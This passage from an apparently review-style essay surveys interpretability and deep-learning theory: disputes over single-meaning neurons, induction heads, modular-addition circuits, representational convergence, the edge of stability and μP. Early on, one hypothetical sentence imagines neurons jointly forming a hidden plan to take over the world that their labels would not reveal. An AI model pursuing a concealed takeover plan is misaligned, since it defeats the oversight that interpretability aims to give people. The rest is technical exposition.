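Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The objection has some merit even for the V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. If a round-faced cat with no V in view activated the neuron, "V shape" would be an incomplete description.

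Clever people can also find a theme in almost anything. To explain Cammarata's idea, Hyperdimensional invented a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then revealed that Italy produces them all. The example illustrates the idea well, but it is also an unintended warning, because readers would probably have accepted other explanations too.

Nanda also objects that labels for individual neurons can miss what the neurons do in combination. A neuron that recognises pointed objects and one that recognises socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world, and their labels would not reveal it. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in the blocks that Cammarata audited, which makes about 1.3 trillion pairs. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers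 understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a person can know what nearly every word in a language means without having read a particular book written in it. The same report quotes Cammarata as accepting that it is an open question how much combinations matter.

In November, Curt Tigges, a colleague of Cammarata's who had also worked on the Leask paper, published a technical follow-up with others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarises its main test. Tigges's team used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of neurons. At every layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero. They left one block, which every token passes through, untouched. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

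By Bushnaq's measure, a rise of 2.9 percent would be equivalent to training a model like Chinchilla with between a quarter and a sixth of the computing power, depending on which constants one uses in Hoffmann's formula. That reduction is smaller than the one Bushnaq reported for inserting one SAE at one layer, even though Tigges's team cut neurons at every layer. The comparison favours neurons, although keeping a neuron does not explain what it does.

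inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons rose about 20-fold, because the largest model has so many more of them. It has about 1.3 million in all, so a fifth is well over a quarter of a million neurons for a single token. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that each neuron has one main job. It does undercut the hope that clean neurons would make any one prediction short enough to follow.

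### What would separate the two accounts

Part of the dispute may be resolved if researchers specify where in the network they expect superposition. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, neurons read from the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through all the layers, and add their results back to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in that stream but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would produce too much noise and because the stream needs compression far more. In Qwen3-32B, the stream is 5,120 numbers wide and has to carry the output of all 1.6 million neurons, which cannot all have perpendicular directions. Anthropic trained its 2024 dictionaries on the residual stream, so even a perfect audit of neurons would not settle what the stream contains.

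The two accounts make different predictions about neurons. If a network packs features into the same neuron because they rarely occur together, those features should be no more alike than features picked at random, and retraining with a new seed should group them differently. Shrinking the network should force more unrelated features together. If Cammarata is right, the features in a neuron should be related, similar groupings should recur after retraining, and shrinking the network should only make the concepts coarser. His work on image models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes supports the last prediction. A similar experiment on language models would train one model at several sizes, with several seeds for each, and save copies during training to see whether new meanings grow out of old ones.

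The audit also needs a control, as Heap's random networks showed. A researcher could make fake neurons by mixing the strongest examples from two real neurons chosen at random, then give real and fake ones to the same AI tools without saying which is which. If the tools find one main job for 90 percent of the real neurons and only 10 percent of the fakes, the audit supports Cammarata's interpretation. If they find one for 70 percent of the fakes, the audit mostly measures how good the tools are at inventing a main job for any set of examples.

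*NeuronScope* (January 2026) could make the judgement less subjective. It treats the text that strongly activates a neuron as a mixture of several groups, each with its own description. An auditor could check whether one description predicts the neuron's response to new text as well as several do. For the cat-and-car neuron, the auditor would only need drawings of bare V shapes at many angles, cats with the V hidden, and round cars.

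Passing all of these tests would not answer Nanda's point about combinations. To answer it, a researcher would have to replace the neurons' outputs, at every layer at once, with outputs predicted from their descriptions. The resulting rise in loss would measure how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions had failed to capture. OpenAI's 2023 project predicted outputs from descriptions one neuron at a time.

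## Circuits and representations: whether different networks learn the same things

Even a perfect account of every neuron in a network describes only that network, unless separately trained networks learn the same things. Interpretability researchers call the hypothesis that they do "universality". *Zoom In* gave it some early support by reporting curve detectors, built from similar circuits, in the early layers of many image-recognition networks. In language models, the best-known candidate for a universal circuit is a small one that continues repeated patterns.

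### Induction heads

In a transformer, neurons work on one token's position at a time, and attention heads move information between positions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads that work together. One example uses the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "urs" now carries the information that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to that position and makes "urs" more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it can't depend on memorised phrases.

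The circuit also causes mistakes. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the passage, every earlier "Mrs" has been followed by "Dursley", and models predict "Potter" worse after acquiring the circuit than before.

Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same short period in which induction heads formed, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final value was about the same in models of many sizes.

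The team also intervened on the models, since two things that happen together may have a common cause. One-layer models can't have the circuit, because the second head needs information from an earlier layer, and they never improved much at using context. When the team changed the design so that a single head could search by the preceding token, one-layer models did improve, and larger models improved earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced learning from context, and eliminated almost all of it in small models without neurons.

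For large models, the team had only correlations, and few saved copies of each model from which to establish the timing, so it only hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models. A later experiment, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removed all the induction heads from three larger models as they predicted made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way of using the context. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

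Induction heads therefore have unusually wide scope for a circuit, and Olsson's team correctly predicted how a change of design would affect them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives, for a much simplified model, that the time they take to appear grows with the square of the context length. But Olsson's measure is based on text prediction. There is much weaker evidence that induction heads explain most of large models' ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt.

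### Addition on a clock face

Language models are too complicated for anyone to check whether two of them use exactly the same method. Researchers have therefore spent a lot of effort on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those but started getting the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. The team then worked out how the trained network did the addition.

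The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3, and combines them with the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

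The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer. Here the right answer, 1, scores 1 and its neighbour 2 scores 0.87. With 113 numbers instead of 12, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours.

The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, each with a different step. Suppose a second circle moves 150 degrees for each hour. The right answer scores 1 on that circle too, for a total of 2, while an answer one hour off scores 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now two hours off, with a total of 1. Nanda's network used five circles.

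The evidence for this account is about as good as any in interpretability. The formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five circles reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. The circuit had also been growing steadily before the sudden jump in test accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a theory of grokking as competition between memorising and generalising circuits predicted two further effects, which experiments then confirmed.

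### From clocks to shuffled cards

One network adding one set of numbers is a narrow case. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be done one after another and undone. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as one of the 120, and the network has to output that one.

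The proposed algorithm assigns each shuffle a matrix instead of an angle, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, and every finite group has a limited list of basic ones. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c, and takes the sum of the diagonal as c's score. Nanda's team had found the special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

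For five cards, the simplest useful representation is a single number, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. It can rule out only half of the answers. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices, and a candidate's score is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. So the right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

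Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups and concluded that all of them used this algorithm, but not always with the same representations. They trained 50 networks on the five-card group, changing only the random starting numbers. Most learned the two representations just described, some learned others, and some learned more than two. The team had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but this was only a loose tendency.

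Chughtai's team called this result weak universality. Networks draw on a common list of possible circuits, but which ones a given network learns is partly arbitrary. Strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuits, did not hold. The weak form resembles the periodic table, which lists the elements but not which ones a particular rock contains, and the team hoped for a similar table of features.

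Even the weak claim has been challenged. Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions as Chughtai's and found a different algorithm from the one Chughtai had described. It sorts the shuffles into classes. Yet Chughtai's account had explained most of the variation in the outputs, and deleting the parts of the network it relied on had ruined performance. Passing those two checks evidently doesn't guarantee that an account is the only one that fits.

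### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers much like Nanda's on modular addition and found that some of them did not add angles. They named Nanda's angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

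| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Total angle (Clock) | Direction of midpoint (Pizza) | Midpoint's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° are opposite ends of the same line. The last two rows show the method's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the clock have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network needs other circles to distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. When Zhong's team left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 33 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 percent, while a Clock network with three got them all. The Pizza method's advantage is that it doesn't multiply its inputs, which is awkward for a network with fixed attention. Changing the network's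 width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two solutions are really one. If a sum this simple had two unrelated solutions, there would seem to be little hope of universality for anything harder. They examined all the neurons belonging to a circle together, including those in networks that Zhong's team had published. In a true Clock, the combined inputs should lie on the rim of a circle, but in both types of network they filled a disc, as midpoints do. On this account, the Clock is possible in theory, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

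The networks' outputs still differ. Zhong's team measured how much a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two inputs, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which 1 means the distance has no effect. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock scored 0.85. Both groups may be right, because networks can start from the same geometry and then process it differently.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chinese remainder theorem to describe what all the solutions have in common. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but only 10 meets both. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though only approximately,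 and the correct answer is the one that fits every set. The team says this covers Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks, and also fits the classes that Stander's team found for shuffles.

Describing algorithms this abstractly risks making universality trivially true, because any two networks that give the same answers use the same algorithm at some level of description. McCracken's version avoids this by making a prediction that could have been wrong. If the numbers wrap around at n, a network should need a number of circles proportional to log n, so going from 100 numbers to 10,000 should only about double the circles. The team trained networks of several designs over a wide range of n, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. The rule has a stated exception for networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs, which use about n/2 circles.

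This is the closest to a law of the findings about circuits, because it relates two quantities, holds across several network designs, and follows from a theory, though it covers only one kind of arithmetic.

### Tracing one answer in a large model

Researchers trace what a commercial language model does one prompt at a time, because nobody can write a formula for everything it does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a substitute that imitates the model's neurons with 30 million dictionary features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, then removed the weak connections and manually grouped related features. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram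 of the steps from prompt to answer.

In one example, the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promoted "Austin".

The graph describes the substitute, so the team tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap shouldn't have worked. But the graph also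 had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut.

The method gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even those graphs show a small fraction of what the model did. The examples they present are selected successes, which they call existence proofs. The graphs are also built from dictionary features, which may not be natural units. A trace like this is good evidence of a mechanism on one prompt in one model, but it gives no reason to expect the same steps in another model, or even for a differently worded question.

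### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Two researchers can also trace the same behaviour in the same model and get different circuits. Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It could check whether at least one is on and whether both are on, and answer "yes" if at least one is on but not both. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answer "yes" if either holds. Both methods give the right answer in all four cases. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives. If a network contains both methods, the circuit for each will pass this test.

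Large models seem to contain a lot of this redundancy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), an automated search extracted circuits from models of different sizes under five input conditions. The connections common to all five circuits retained 71 percent of the performance in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, but only 14 percent in a model with 1.4 billion. Yet circuits found under one condition worked under the others, and the connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits closed the gap, so the search seems to have picked different routes through the same computation.

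This is fairly encouraging for generality, because the mechanism was more stable than any one diagram of it. But strict agreement fell steadily as models grew, and the largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards. A single extracted circuit is probably best treated as one sample, so the search should be repeated before comparing two models.

A circuit can also look universal because it includes parts that the model uses for many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for six different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task. So researchers who choose finer components can explain more, but will find fewer that recur.

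### Circuits across model families

Comparing two model families is harder still, because the neurons and dictionary items in one have no labelled counterparts in the other. *Beyond Patching* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how similar the circuits for different tasks are within each model, then comparing the patterns of similarity. It used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size from another developer. The tasks fell into nearly the same groups in both models, such as those for comparing numbers, matching verbs to subjects, and recalling facts. But the components that all the tasks shared were in the early layers of GPT-2 and in the middle and later layers of Pythia. The similarities were also weaker in Pythia, where the measurements were noisier, so noise may explain part of the apparent difference in layers.

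*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, has a similar result. The ranking of how much is shared across languages was the same in all the models, but the amount differed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found circuits for animacy, the difference between living and non-living things, in GPT-2 and in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Its overlap figures compare circuits within each model, so they can't show that the circuits work alike across models.

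Universality would be more useful if it allowed predictions about behaviour, but few researchers have tried to make them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located a reference circuit for arithmetic and used it to predict, problem by problem, whether a model's ability would carry over to numbers written in another format. Knowing that a model uses one circuit for both "7 + 5" and "seven plus five" would give an evaluator a mechanistic reason, which a correlation between two test scores can't provide, to trust a test given only in digits.

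### Whether whole representations converge

Some researchers compare everything that networks represent, rather than their circuits. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as AI models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learned from pictures or from text. The name comes from Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality. On this view, photographs and captions are both shadows of the same reality, and a good enough model of either would recover that reality.

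To test this, Huh's team gave photographs to image models and the photographs' captions to language models. The models' activations are lists of different lengths whose entries mean different things, so the team couldn't compare them directly. Instead, it checked whether the photographs an image model places closest together have captions that a language model also places close together. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the image model are also among its ten nearest in the language model, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. With 1,024 photographs, chance alone would give about 0.01. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

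Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and it also rose with capability. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores like this can rise for reasons unrelated to what the models learned. Larger models produce longer lists of numbers, and with a limited set of inputs, longer lists look more alike even if they are random. Larger models also have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

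Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that every photograph has the wrong one, and repeat the whole calculation many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated inputs seldom exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both have a corrected score of 0.2, and the apparent convergence is gone.

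Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They found the same pattern with video models in place of image models. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close together, but not in how far apart things are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

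Others have since disputed both halves of that conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the models' agreement about neighbours collapsed on collections of up to 15 million items. Each model found a closer match in the larger collection, but the models no longer found the same one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that this is at least partly a matter of scale, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, while ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. In their tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The models might agree that a photograph of a terrier belongs with other dogs but disagree about which of ten thousand terriers it most resembles.

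Shi and colleagues also think Gröger's correction can remove too much, because the threshold for the best match over all layers rises with model size. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, which would mean larger models become less like image models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question, which seems right on this evidence. The agreement about broad neighbourhoods is better supported, but its apparent strength depends on the researcher's choices.

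*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have also reached no consensus on what the models would be converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same reality. Pictures of dogs resemble one another, and so do captions about dogs, so two models could group them alike by using quite different clues. Shuffling the captions rules out chance but not this explanation.

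Overlapping neighbours show that two models carry similar information, which meets only the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three criteria. The second requires showing that both models use the shared structure. A researcher could, for instance, translate one model's activations into the other's format, insert them into the second model, and check that it behaves as if it had received the original input.

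## Laws of training: the edge of stability and learning mechanics

A law about gradient descent could hold for two trained networks even if they share no features or circuits, because gradient descent produced both. Researchers have found one such law, measured it in many kinds of network, and explained a good part of it.

The law concerns the shape of the loss surface. Picture every possible setting of a network's parameters as a point on a landscape, with the loss as the height. At each step, gradient descent moves the parameters downhill by the slope times the learning rate, η, a small number that the developer chooses. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes along a given direction, and the sharpness, S, is the curvature in the most curved direction. (Formally, S is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)

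### A ceiling on sharpness

Consider a valley with curvature S in one direction. At a distance x from the bottom, the loss is ½Sx² and the slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Let η be 0.02. If the curvature is 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than before. If the curvature is 110, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so x lands further away.

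| Steps | Position, curvature 90 | Position, curvature 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38 |

The multiplier is −1 at the boundary between the two cases, so S = 2/η, which is 100 here. The traditional advice is to choose a learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below this threshold.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which calculates every step from all the training data. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run. The researchers called this regime the edge of stability.

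They saw this behavior in eleven network designs trained on 5,000 small photographs, and in larger image networks and a transformer trained on text. In one image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the steps were small enough that no ceiling applied. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while training at a learning rate of 0.16 finished in 329 steps. For networks like this one, any practical learning rate therefore brings training to the edge of stability.

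The law also holds under intervention. When the team lowered the learning rate partway through a run, moving the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold. They also tried momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. In theory, the threshold for one common version is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there.

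There are exceptions. The sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that in networks trained on inputs altered to fool them, the sharpness rises at first, then oscillates with a downward trend.

### How gradient descent steadies itself

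The quadratic valley explains the threshold, but it also implies that training should diverge once a network crosses the threshold. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why this doesn't happen. A real valley's curvature varies, and bouncing across the valley pushes the parameters towards places where the curvature is lower.

A toy case in which the curvature S is itself a parameter shows why. The loss ½Sx² has a slope of ½x² in the S direction, so each step of gradient descent lowers S by ηx²/2. Suppose the rest of training raises S by 1 per step, and η is again 0.02. When x is 1, S rises by 0.99 per step. When x is 10, the two effects cancel, and when x is 20, S falls by 3 per step.

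The result is a cycle. The sharpness climbs past 100 and the bouncing grows. Once the bouncing is large enough, it drives the sharpness back below 100, where the bouncing dies down and the climb resumes. In general, the change in sharpness per step is approximately

η(α − βx²/2)

where α is the strength of the upward push and β (not the momentum fraction) measures how strongly the sharpness responds to the bouncing. In the toy case, α is 50 and β is 1. With a change of variables, the equations for the cycle become those that ecologists use for populations of predators and prey.

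Damian and colleagues tested their full equations on three small networks, including a two-layer transformer, and the equations closely predicted the loss and the sharpness. But their analysis covers only one unstable direction, and in practice several directions reach the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle several directions by averaging over the bouncing. They calculate how much bouncing would hold every unstable direction exactly at the threshold, then derive the smooth path that the parameters follow on average. This path stayed close to the real one over long stretches of training in six network designs.

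The method is less accurate at high learning rates, with cross-entropy, and in networks that use ReLU or other activation functions with sharp corners. The derivation is informal, and the calculation takes so much compute that the team could test it only on small networks. Even so, the theory gives a fuller explanation than any scaling law has. The threshold follows from the update rule, with no fitted constants, and the theory also predicts the path of the parameters.

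### Batches and language models

Developers almost never use full-batch gradient descent. They calculate each step from a small random batch of data, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that adjusts each parameter's step size separately, and they lower the learning rate as training goes on. Cohen and Kaur's team had noticed that with small batches the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proposes measuring the curvature on the batch used for each step instead, and reports that this "batch sharpness" reaches 2/η.

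Two teams have looked for the edge of stability in language models. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models with up to 787 million parameters. At various points in training, they replaced the loss surface with a quadratic approximation and continued training on the approximation. In one example, training stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the model was close to the edge. Models were often close to the edge, but not when the learning rate became low enough, as it can towards the end of a run, or when the batches were too small.

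Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, take a different view of small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate in a 150-million-parameter model, and concluded that most training happens at the edge whatever the batch size. They say that with small batches, random differences between batches bring training to the edge, and that a test that changes only the learning rate cannot distinguish this from the original effect.

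Both results support the idea that training tends to run close to instability. But researchers have had to redefine the edge to extend it beyond full-batch training, and how widely the law holds depends partly on the definition they choose. The original version, which defines the edge as a single number calculable beforehand, is still well established only for full-batch training.

### Why curvature rises

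Damian and colleagues assume that something pushes the sharpness up, and nobody has fully explained what. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the rise occurs only when the learning rate is small enough for the sharpness to settle above its starting value. Developers can use this condition to predict when the sharpness will rise, but it doesn't explain the cause.

One partial answer is the size of the weights, the parameters that multiply a network's inputs and activations. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and must turn an input of 1 into an output of 4. If both weights end up at 2, the sharpness is 2² + 2² = 8 (taking half the squared error as the loss). For an output of 9, with both weights at 3, the sharpness is 18. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) derives a similar sum of squares for networks with two layers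 of weights. The weights first shrink and then grow during training, which would explain why the sharpness often dips before it climbs.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists other partial results, including a proof that sharpness rises in two-layer linear networks. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) traces a different kind of sharpening to noise that affects some training labels more than others, but its theory doesn't produce the edge of stability. Each account works for a simplified network, and none predicts how far sharpness would rise in a realistic one if nothing stopped it.

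### Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

Developers choose a learning rate by trying several, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small network and reuse its best learning rate, but this fails with the usual settings. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image network shifted roughly tenfold as its layers widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons.

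A small calculation shows why the same learning rate changes a wider network's output more. Suppose a network has n neurons, and its output is the sum of n products uv, where u is a neuron's incoming weight and v its outgoing weight. Developers usually start with random weights, with u around 1 and v around 1/√n in size. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is around 1 however many neurons there are. A training step then adds θu to each v, which adds θu² to each product. These additions all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the output changes by about θn. The same learning rate therefore changes the output 32 times as much in a network 32 times as wide.

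The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, fixes this by dividing the learning rate for the outgoing weights by n and rescaling the other layers' rates and the starting weights by similar reasoning. With μP, the best learning rate for an image network 128 neurons wide was also the best at 8,192. The team then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7 percent as much compute as pretraining.

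Under μP, settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data do not transfer, and the team had only experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for linear networks. Still, μP passes the prediction test, because the theory gave the rule for rescaling the settings before anyone had trained the large model, and this saves developers money.

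### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, regard both successes as early pieces of a larger theory, which they call learning mechanics. Jeremy Cohen, who led the 2021 work on the edge of stability, is one of the paper's 14 authors. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

| Line of evidence | Example | What is still missing |
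|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that people can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear parts learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solvable model with the nonlinear parts left in |
| Infinite limits | An infinitely wide network either learns new features or keeps its original ones, depending on how its starting weights scale | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
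| Simple empirical laws | Loss scaling and the edge of stability | The scaling exponents and the cause of rising curvature |
| Settings whose effects researchers can separate | Learning rates that transfer under μP | An account of why transfer works so well at ordinary widths |
| Behaviour shared by different systems | Image generators of different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures | An agreed way to measure similarity |

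The line of work on shared behaviour is the weakest, since it relies partly on the claim that representations converge, which other researchers dispute. The line of work on settings is the strongest. Simon and colleagues compare it to the Reynolds number in physics, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. They can use this number to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, though nobody can predict the path of each drop.

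Proponents of learning mechanics want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it should start from the way networks train and eventually derive anything it first assumes, and "humble" means that it should state where it stops working. The account of the edge of stability is mathematical and predictive, and its limits are fairly clear, but it won't be fundamental until someone derives the rise in curvature.

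They think mechanistic interpretability is still largely qualitative and depends more on people's judgement than on equations. They don't mean this as a criticism, because work on meaning is bound to be hard to express mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, for example. They propose that learning mechanics be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Researchers in learning mechanics would work out when the assumptions made in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in activation space. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, as they did with induction heads.

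One objection that Simon and colleagues answer is that researchers have sought a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that the networks most worth studying are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep looking for a theory, but they aren't evidence that one exists. The edge of stability is better evidence, because a good explanation appeared about 18 months after it was measured.

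Another objection is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than large language models. Proponents of learning mechanics reply that partial theories can be useful long before anyone has a complete one, and μP supports this. Others object that the field needs a theory of data instead, and the proponents answer that it needs both. This is a substantial concession, because the analysis of the edge of stability treats the loss as a black box and would apply to almost any data.

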